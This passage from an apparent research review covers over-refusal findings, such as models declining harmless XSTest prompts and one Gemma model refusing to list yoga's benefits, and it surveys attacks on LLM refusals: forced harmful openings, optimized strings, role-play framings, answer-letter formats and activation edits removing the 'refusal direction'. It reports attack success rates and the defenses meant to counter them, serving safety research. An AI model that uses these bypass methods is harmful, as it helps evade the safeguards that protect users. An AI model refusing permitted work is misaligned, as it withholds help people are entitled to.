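| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |

The penalty clearly works, but the tokens are a doubtful sign of incomplete learning. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so wherever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability. Harmful contexts also had more of these tokens at the start of the answer (45) than later (35), although safety training changed the model most at the start. Bach and colleagues attribute the early tokens to competition between the old preferences and the new.

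*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) draws the most pessimistic conclusion, that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well they are optimized. It argues that the gradient at each position depends on how much the token there still affects whether the whole answer is harmful, so once earlier tokens have determined that, later ones get no gradient.

The two explanations differ on what developers can fix. If the model learns little at late positions simply because they are late, a refusal that comes late in an answer should be hard to teach. If it learns little there because the base model already predicts those tokens well, a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer should be easy to teach, because it is surprising and produces a large loss. The evidence so far favors the second explanation.

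### Training on answers that begin badly

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on exactly such interruptions. Each of their 256 recovery examples has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training minimizes

−ln P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)

Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100, and the refusal breaks in wherever the harmful text stops, often in the middle of a sentence. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers, to keep the rest of its behavior the same. These are the attack success rates on HEx-PHI, before and after they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way:

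| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized strings | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General helpfulness fell slightly. On a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers that the judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Lyu and colleagues' results show that the harmful beginnings, not the extra refusals alone, account for the improvement against forced openings. They trained two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same requests and refusals, one with the harmful beginnings and one without. A forced opening of 25 tokens then succeeded 3.8% of the time against the first copy and 75.3% against the second. Both copies learned by imitation, so this large difference came from the examples rather than the training method.

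Recovery weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Against the same recovery-trained copy, a 100-token opening succeeded 20.9% of the time. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested openings of up to 500 tokens on a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B, which refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set. The original chat model refused at most 1.3%. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper describes as strongly deep-aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

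Recovery also transfers only partly to other positions. Lyu and colleagues let the model begin a refusal, then inserted 25 tokens of harmful text partway through. These insertions succeeded 18.4% of the time against the recovery-trained copy, nearly five times the rate for a forced opening of the same length. For another copy, they tried 32 insertion points in each training refusal and trained on the one where the model most favored a harmful continuation. Against that copy, insertions succeeded 2.7% of the time and forced openings 6.5%. Each copy therefore recovered best from the kind of interruption it had trained on.

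The benefit doesn't reliably survive further training either. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests, which is lower than the original model's 88.9% but still high. After harmless fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rate was only 2.1%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, however, 50 steps of ordinary instruction training on harmless data cut a recovery-trained Gemma's refusals from 90% to 10%. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues forced the first 100 tokens of the response, while Qi and colleagues used plain requests. A model can apparently lose the ability to recover while it still refuses ordinary requests.

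Recovery training also works with rewards. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When four of these models had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, their safety scores fell by an average of 36.4%. Their training method, RECAP, starts some attempts at harmful requests from unsafe reasoning and some attempts at harmless requests from overcautious reasoning. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to abandon the bad start to score well. In the earlier example, every attempt of this kind would begin with the compliant opening, so learning to recover would gain 0.9 instead of 0.009.

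RECAP raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. It also raised helpfulness by 7.8% on prompts that tend to provoke over-refusal. The gain on disguised requests is more surprising because those tests didn't force the model's opening words. Practice at abandoning bad reasoning may also help models resist disguised requests.

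### Reusing the refusal signal late in the answer

Zhang and colleagues found a way to restore refusals deep in an answer without retraining the model. Chat software places special tokens between the user's message and the model's answer to mark where the answer begins. In training, refusals nearly always come right after these tokens, and the model's tendency to refuse seems to be tied to them. Inserting the same tokens in the middle of a harmful answer often made models refuse at that point.

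Any-Depth Alignment uses this in two ways. In the simpler version, the software pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, makes a copy of the answer so far, adds the marker tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the model refuses, the user sees the refusal and the answer stops. If it doesn't, the software throws the copy away and the answer continues. The second version generates no extra text. A linear probe reads the model's activations at the inserted marker and stops the answer if it detects harm. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B after a forced opening of 500 tokens, as ranges over four test sets:

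| | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% |
| Marker tokens, model continues | 79–94% |
| Marker tokens, probe | 99.7–100% |

The probe also cut the success rate of four common prompt attacks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%, and it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught over 99% of harmful answers that began with a forced 100-token opening.

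These results suggest that a model can keep information about harm long after it has stopped acting on it. The signal became clearer as the answer got longer, perhaps because a long harmful answer contains more evidence of harm than the request did. But the probe is a separate classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled conversations, so when the probe stops an answer, the system works more like a filter than a model that refuses, even though the probe reads the model's activations. The simpler version is a better test of the model's own refusals, and it did less well on weakly aligned models such as a DeepSeek reasoning model.

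Both versions need control of the software that runs the model, so someone who runs an open-weight model can switch the checks off. Some harmful text may also reach the user before the next check.

### Depth and the name of the method

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the influence of the first tokens and uses them for an explicit decision, rather than aiming for depth. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards it only for making the right decision and then writing any reply. The change from training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. When Ma and colleagues forced a decision to refuse, the reply was safe every time, even before training.

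They also compared methods on the same multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over a conversation. These are average shares of safe replies:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Imitation | 75.9% | 59.9% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 80.2% |
| Explicit decision with reinforcement learning | 90.4% | 93.4% |

Reinforcement learning did best on both models, but only the models trained with it had an explicit decision line, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line and kept the reward, safety fell on every test. The share of XSTest's safe prompts that the trained models refused also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. Imitation did better than DPO on one model and worse on the other.

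No one has yet cleanly measured the depth of refusals for each training method separately. Qi and colleagues examined chat models trained with a mixture of methods, and Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers only imitation and DPO. Policy-reasoning training is the least certain case. Its examples put pages of reasoning before the refusal, which might make the decision harder to overturn, or might just move the weak point to the start of the reasoning, as Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest.

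Training with imitation, preferences or rewards can produce a refusal that depends on its first few words. Imitation and rewards have also both produced models that recover from a bad opening, when the training included such openings. To predict how a model will respond to a forced opening, it is probably more useful to know whether its training included bad openings than which method its developers used.

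## The refusal direction inside the model

The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* detected signs of harm inside models that were still writing harmful answers. Other researchers have edited a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to see how its refusals change. In many chat models, changing them along a single direction is enough to switch refusals off or on. This result bears directly on only one kind of robustness, resistance to activation edits.

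### Activations and the difference in means

A model represents each token of a request as a long list of numbers, which its layers adjust one after another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. At the last token of the prompt, they can carry information about the whole request, because the model has processed all of it by then.

A list of numbers can also describe a point in space, just as two numbers describe a point on a map. A direction is then a fixed pattern of change, such as three steps east for every four steps north. To find a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, researchers usually take the difference in means:

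r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Suppose a model used only two numbers per token and had these activations on four requests:

| | Activation | Position along the direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request 1 | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Harmful request 2 | (6, 6) | 8.4 |
| Harmless request 1 | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Harmless request 2 | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

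The harmful requests average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2), so r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. The last column is each activation's position along this arrow. For the first request, it is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2.

A gap like this is only a correlation, so researchers test whether the direction affects the model's behavior by changing the activations and looking at the output. Adding r to the first harmless activation moves it to (4, 7), at position 8.0, which is in the harmful range. Removing the direction from the first harmful activation subtracts 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.32, 0.24), at position 0. Neither change affects the part of the activation at right angles to r.

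### Switching refusals off and on

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tested it on new requests.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and many of their answers were harmful, which suggests that they need the direction in order to refuse. Adding the direction produced refusals in a test on 100 harmless instructions, which suggests that it is also sufficient to cause refusal. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

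The removal does not seem to have worked by damaging the model in general. Without the direction, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 points of its usual result on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. But scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods, some of which are close to topics that models refuse.

Some of the 13 models had learned to refuse through imitation and others through preference optimization, and both tests worked on both groups. So having a refusal direction can't explain why one training method would give more robust refusals than another, although the details of the direction might differ by method. Part of the direction may form before post-training. In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a LessWrong post, directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the finished model, and directions from any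 stage of post-training had a much larger effect.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that a model can have many such directions, although the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper suggests that each has only one. They used an optimization procedure, rather than averages, to search for directions that pass both tests. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they studied, these directions formed cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more. If b₁ and b₂ are the basic directions of a cone, then 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ also controls refusal.

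Every model tested had cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions increased. Larger models supported larger cones, perhaps because they use more numbers to represent each token. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model uses 5,120, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

The basic directions of a cone are at right angles to each other, but they aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers mix the numbers. Removing one direction early on also weakened another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other equally strong at every layer, and they found several that met this stricter test. In a small Gemma model, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers,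 and removing four or more produced more than removing the difference-in-means direction.

A search like this could find directions that control refusal when researchers manipulate them directly but that no text would ever affect. Wollschläger and colleagues checked this for one of the independent directions by optimizing nonsense strings to suppress it. The strings got past refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Text can therefore suppress at least one of these directions, though the strings were nothing like an ordinary rewording.

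So removing one direction is often enough to stop a model refusing, but it isn't the only direction that would work.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The model refused nearly all the harmful requests in the difference-in-means calculation, so the resulting direction could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mix of the two. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by examining harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

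They compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the request itself, the mistakes grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. At the last of the marker tokens before the answer, the mistakes grouped by what the model was about to do. The difference in means at the first place gives a harm direction, and at the second a refusal direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

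Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to show that the two do different things. They asked the model whether a given request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", even though "No" meant the request was harmless. The refusal direction seems to promote words that sound like a refusal, whatever they mean in context.

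In the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that replying "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that "refusal direction" is a label for what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by directly producing refusal tokens. This would fit with the evidence that refusals depend on their first few words.

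How separate the two directions are depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that they were closely aligned around the twelfth layer and nearly at right angles in the late layers. The two are also separate in a newer reasoning model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, where *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16. But the information that triggers refusal varied across the four models in that study. It was harm in two, broad moral content in one, and unclear in the fourth.

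Over-refusal also shows that refusing a request is separate from representing it as harmful. Kwon trained a probe for harm on the small Qwen model that refused many harmless requests containing alarming words. The probe gave those requests an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful requests without alarming words, so the model was often refusing requests that it did not represent as harmful.

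### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

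Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. In Gemma, each raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful requests and 93% on harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One produced remarks about not being human, another brief expressions of confusion, and others moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

These figures may make the directions look more alike than they are, because rates near 100% leave little room for differences. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, refusals rose somewhat more slowly for the directions unrelated to safety. With the direction for incomplete requests, the refusal rate on harmful requests reached only 65% in Llama and 50% in Qwen.

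Removing directions revealed larger differences. On a shared set of requests that Gemma had refused, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal turned at most 14% of the refusals into answers. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81% into answers (and 70% and 87% in the other two models). The 11 directions therefore seem to share a part that an average over many kinds of refusal captures better. Joad and colleagues found more evidence of this when they broke the activations down into simpler features. A small core was active across all kinds of refusal, while many other features were specific to one style or topic.

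This also means that a test of "the" refusal direction depends on which requests went into the average.

### When the answer must be a letter

A change of format can stop the refusal signal from forming. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without the answer options. Without the options, Llama refused some questions more than half the time. When it had to choose a letter, it almost never refused, and it answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

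The instruction to reply with only a letter reduced refusal, not the options themselves. The study measured refusal by the probability that the answer would start with "I", which opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. On questions that Llama usually refused, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options without this instruction, and about 0.05 when it included both.

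Some of that drop is expected, because an instruction to answer with a letter makes every other first word less likely. But the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction also fell, from 0.11 to 0.12 for the open questions to under 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that most promoted the answer letters. The probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, although most of the refusal signal did not come back. The evidence from Qwen is weaker. The letter instruction had the same effect on its answers, but the change along the refusal direction was small and noisy, and disabling heads didn't restore refusals.

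Did the models still recognize the harm? The study did not measure this separately. A correct answer shows that the model understood the question, not that it represented the question as harmful, and the refusal direction can't settle the matter if harm has a direction of its own. There are at least two possibilities:

- The model recognized the harm and followed the format instruction anyway. This would be a case of competing objectives, like the instructions about phrasing that led GPT-4 to comply, and a counterexample to the premise that rules which track meaning survive reframing.
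- The model took the question for an exam item and registered less harm. The failure would then be one of recognition. This is plausible because even the open questions were much less aligned with the refusal direction than plainly harmful requests, which scored 0.34.

A probe for harm on the question's own tokens, with and without the letter instruction, could help tell these apart. The instruction may also do more than reframe the question. A letter reveals less than a written explanation, so a model that tracked meaning perfectly might still refuse less often when asked only for a letter.

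### From one direction to fragile refusals

Arditi and colleagues concluded that their results show how brittle safety training is. It is clearly brittle against anyone who can edit a model's activations or weights. But someone who can only type has to find words that produce the activations needed to avoid a refusal while still asking for the same thing, so the results don't show that rewording a request will work.

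Take two versions of the two-number model, both of which refuse whenever an activation lies beyond position 5:

| | Plain harmful request | Same request, reworded | Direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 7.8 (refuses) | 7.5 (refuses) | 0 (answers) |
| Model B | 7.8 (refuses) | 3.1 (answers) | 0 (answers) |

Both models have a single refusal direction, and removing it disables refusal equally well in both, but only Model B is vulnerable to rewording. A model with several independent refusal mechanisms that all responded only to alarming words would be easy to get around with a synonym, even though it would be hard to edit.

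Arditi and colleagues' own data include a partial comparison. They tested a permanent version of the edit alongside two kinds of prompt attack on HarmBench requests, with each model's default system prompt. These are the attack success rates:

| | Direction removed | Human-written attack prompts | Automated rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
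| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 31.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 42.2% | 54.5% |

The Qwen models were more vulnerable to every attack, so vulnerability to the edit may partly predict vulnerability to rewording. Within the Llama-2 family, though, the smallest model was the most vulnerable to the edit but no more vulnerable to automated rewording than the largest. The edit's success also depended on the system prompt. Without it, the edit succeeded on 61% to 80% of requests to the Llama-2 models.

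To connect the direction with rewording, researchers would have to show that successful rewordings work by weakening the refusal signal. Some evidence of this kind exists for other attacks. Arditi and colleagues found that one optimized string lowered a small Qwen model's activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave Llama-2-13B different personas and found a correlation of 0.963 between the model's position along the refusal direction and the success rate of an attack. These are correlations within single models, so a third factor could affect both the refusal signal and the attack's success.

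Role-play provides better evidence. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested three model families by placing harmful requests and matched harmless ones inside the same fictional framings. When the framing stopped a model from refusing, the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but shrank where the answer began. It shrank less when the model still refused. Chowdhury and colleagues then reversed this internal change without editing the prompt, and the refusals returned. This causally links one kind of reframing to the refusal signal and suggests that the models still represented the harm.

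Other rewordings fail to trigger refusal for different reasons. Ifebi and colleagues, whose probe detected harm in all but the rarest languages, found that in moderately rare ones the harm registered too weakly along the refusal direction. Chua and colleagues compared three attacks and found a different pattern for each:

| | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
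| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Automated rewording | Suppressed | Active |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The attacks in the second row succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so a model's position along one direction evidently isn't enough to predict whether it will refuse.

Chua and colleagues also tried to strengthen the link between the harm direction and the refusal direction by training models to activate both on harmful requests, before and during the answer. Across four prompt attacks, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and over-refusal fell slightly. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, so the stronger link may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that measuring how reliably a reworded harmful request activates the refusal direction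 is more useful than checking whether a model has one. If models trained by different methods on the same data differed in that reliability, and the difference matched their refusal rates, this would provide a mechanism connecting the training method to robustness.

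## Refusals copied from example answers

Imitation training scores a model in the same way whether the example answer is a refusal or a recipe. For a request x and an example answer with tokens y₁…yₙ, the loss used in the earlier 20-token example has the general form

L = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)]

averaged over all the examples. Developers usually mix refusals with ordinary helpful answers, and a small share of refusals goes a long way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that about 5% is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of plainly toxic prompts.

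The loss has no term for a wrong answer. Each training step raises the raw score of the example's next token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that a model can start its answer to the wallet request with three words, and the example starts with "Sorry":

| First word | Probability before training | Push on its raw score |
| --- | --- | --- |
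| "Sorry" | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| "Sure" | 0.6 | −0.6 |

"Unfortunately" could have started an equally good refusal, but training makes it less likely because it isn't the word in the example. Training lowers the probability of "Sure" more, but only because the model was more likely to say it, not because it leads to pickpocketing tips. The model also gets no reason for the refusal unless the example includes one, so what it learns depends heavily on the examples developers choose.

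### What the model copies

The simplest example answer is a bare refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Other examples give reasoning before the refusal. In a third approach, another model writes the answers while playing an upright character, so that the refusals express the character's values.

All three use the same loss, but reasoning changes what the model has to predict. If T is the reasoning and y is the refusal, the loss splits into two parts:

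−ln P(T, y | x) = −ln P(T | x) − ln P(y | x, T)

A list of alarming words isn't enough to predict the reasoning. The refusal is usually easy to predict because it follows naturally from the reasoning's conclusion that the request is harmful.

### Shortcuts in direct refusals

Models trained to copy refusals can learn to refuse harmless requests that share details with the harmful ones in their training data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by rewriting harmful training requests as harmless ones. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. Before training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the rewritten requests. After imitation training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training data also included ordinary harmless examples,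 it still refused 71%.

Harmless training examples that resembled the harmful ones were better at preventing refusals of harmless requests. The model refused 96% of the harmless requests in a separate test when trained with about 22,000 ordinary examples, but 56% when trained with 248 matched ones. However, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests was higher with the matched examples, at 8.0% compared with 1.4%. These models were unusually prone to refuse, and the one trained with ordinary examples refused 96% of grade-school arithmetic problems, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to commercial chatbots.

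Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, looked for shortcuts in the other direction, where a model fails to refuse a disguised request. They trained Llama 3.1 base models on direct refusals and helpful answers, all written by GPT-4o. A larger training set made the 8-billion-parameter model safer on plain harmful requests (attack success fell from 7.5% to 3.5%) and on past-tense ones (66% to 50%). But role-play attacks succeeded more often (31.5% to 45.5%), as did persuasive rewordings (84% to 92%). This is roughly what we would expect if adding plainly worded examples doesn't show the model whether to judge requests by their wording or their meaning. But the larger set also had a higher proportion of helpful answers, which may have made the model more compliant.

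Wang and colleagues argue that the model has the knowledge to resist these attacks but that direct refusals don't reliably draw on it. To test this, they sampled many answers to each request and counted an attack as a failure if a classifier judged even one answer safe. With 64 samples, the success rate of role-play attacks fell from 45.5% to 5.0%. This test is very lenient. A model that answers harmfully 95% of the time would give 64 harmful answers in a row only about 4% of the time (0.95⁶⁴), so it would appear to resist about 96% of attacks.

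They also plotted the model's activations. Plain harmful requests formed a group separate from harmless ones, while disguised requests overlapped with the harmless group. Wang and colleagues connect this to a standard result about learning from one kind of data and testing on another:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + distance between the two kinds of data + irreducible error

The distance is between the model's internal representations of disguised and plain requests. More plain examples can reduce the training error without bringing disguised requests any closer to plain ones. The plot supports the idea of a shortcut, but it compresses thousands of dimensions into a few. Probes in other studies have detected harm in requests that models went on to answer, so an overlap in a plot doesn't mean the information is missing.

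### Adding reasoning to the example

Wang and colleagues' alternative was to train on reasoning as well as refusals. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request along with general guidelines, which told it to work in steps, reflect on its progress and score how safe its reasoning was. The final answer had to take the scores into account. Other models filtered out examples that ignored the guidelines or didn't refuse. Wang and colleagues then removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained on the rest by ordinary imitation. These are the attack success rates after training on the larger set:

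| | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Role-play prompts | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Fake cipher with role-play | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasive rewording | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| Repeated automated rewording | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |

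The models had not trained on any of the attacks below the first row, so imitation can produce refusals that hold on unfamiliar attacks. But a better rule may not explain all of the improvement, because the reasoning-trained models also write out their reasoning when they answer, which gives them more computation to apply what they learned.

In a smaller experiment, training on step-by-step reasoning instead of direct refusals barely lowered the success rate of role-play attacks, from 31.5% to 30.0%. Adding reflection and safety scores reduced it to 11.0%, and also requiring the answer to follow from the scores reduced it to 4.5%. Without that last requirement, one model gave its own reasoning the worst possible safety score and still wrote the harmful answer.

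Refusals with reasoning aren't always better examples than direct ones, because the source of the reasoning also matters. When a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the examples instead of GPT-4o, the trained 8B model answered 18% of plain harmful requests and 64% of past-tense ones, which is worse than the model trained on direct refusals. More detailed guidelines reduced these rates to 2% and 34%.

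Wang and colleagues did not report over-refusal for the models trained on direct refusals, so some of the gain could come from refusing more often in general. The evidence they do give is reassuring, since a version of Llama 3 8B trained with reasoning scored 92% on XSTest (higher means less over-refusal), compared with 95% for Meta's own chat version and 88% for GPT-4o.

### Copying a character

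In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a character. They had Qwen3-Max invent an honest, kind and principled person, then answer questions from personality tests and a survey of values as that person. Qwen3-Max also turned these questions into everyday situations, such as meeting new neighbors. Refusals made up only a small part of the training data. Qwen3-Max wrote them in character for 240 harmful requests.

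The baseline used the same 240 requests, with refusals written out of character, and ordinary conversations in place of the character's answers. The two datasets had almost the same number of tokens. Pang and colleagues tested four base models and two that already had instruction training. In this table, each arrow goes from the baseline to the character-trained model:

| | Success of attack prompts | Success of a forced opening | Safe XSTest prompts fully answered |
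| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.9% → 1.5% | 65.1% → 23.3% | 24.4% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% → 13.7% | 42.6% → 16.5% | 30.0% → 54.0% |
| LRC-4B | 59.7% → 48.4% | 12.7% → 5.0% | 49.6% → 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.2% → 27.0% | 41.3% → 19.6% | 24.0% → 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 51.3% → 55.3% | 17.2% → 28.6% | 26.4% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.3% → 7.2% | 6.7% → 1.9% | 56.8% → 66.4% |

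On AdvBench, which didn't overlap with the training data, attack success fell from 16.7% to 2.3% for Gemma and from 5.2% to 0.6% for Llama. The character helped most with forced openings, where all four base models improved by more than half. It didn't reliably help the models that already had instruction training. Pang and colleagues suggest those models have a settled way of behaving, which is harder to replace.

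It is less clear how well the refusals transfer to new topics. On a Chinese test, after baseline training, forced openings against Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 0.86 times as often on topics missing from the training data as on familiar ones. After character training, the ratio was 0.55. Both ratios are below 1, so the missing topics may have been easier to refuse.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the character's values. The baseline refusals sometimes gave reasons too. When asked how to force employees to sign illegal contracts, Qwen3-Max cited labor law when answering out of character, and professional ethics and human dignity when answering in character. The two datasets differed much more in their harmless examples than in their refusals. Character-trained Gemma fully answered 42.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, but only 9.6% when Pang and colleagues left the everyday situations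 out of the training data. Much of the reduction in over-refusal therefore seems to depend on the harmless examples.

### Does imitation only memorize?

Some researchers think that better examples can't solve the problem because imitation itself generalizes badly. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on one set of rules and tested it on another. In a card game where the model had to make 24 from four cards, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". These are the scores under the new rules, using text only:

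| | Card game | Navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the compared training | 11.5% | 80.8% |
| After more imitation | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 91.8% |

Imitation training made the model much worse at following the new rules here. However, reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some imitation training, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilize the format of its answers.

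Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute the poor generalization of imitation-trained models to their training data. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. An imitation-trained Qwen model solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the four moves. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

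Their fix was to use random words for the moves in each training example and explain them in the prompt. They also tried training on written-out reasoning. These are the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban:

| | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves (three versions) | Larger puzzles with two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, fixed prompts | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Imitation, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
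| Imitation, reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| Imitation, varied prompts and reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the failures on new names but not on harder puzzles, where reasoning examples helped. Using both also beat reinforcement learning on most versions of the card game. This is strong evidence that imitation can do more than memorize, but weaker evidence that it can replace reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples came from a model that had learned each task through reinforcement learning, so the imitation-trained models may have copied some of the benefits of that training.

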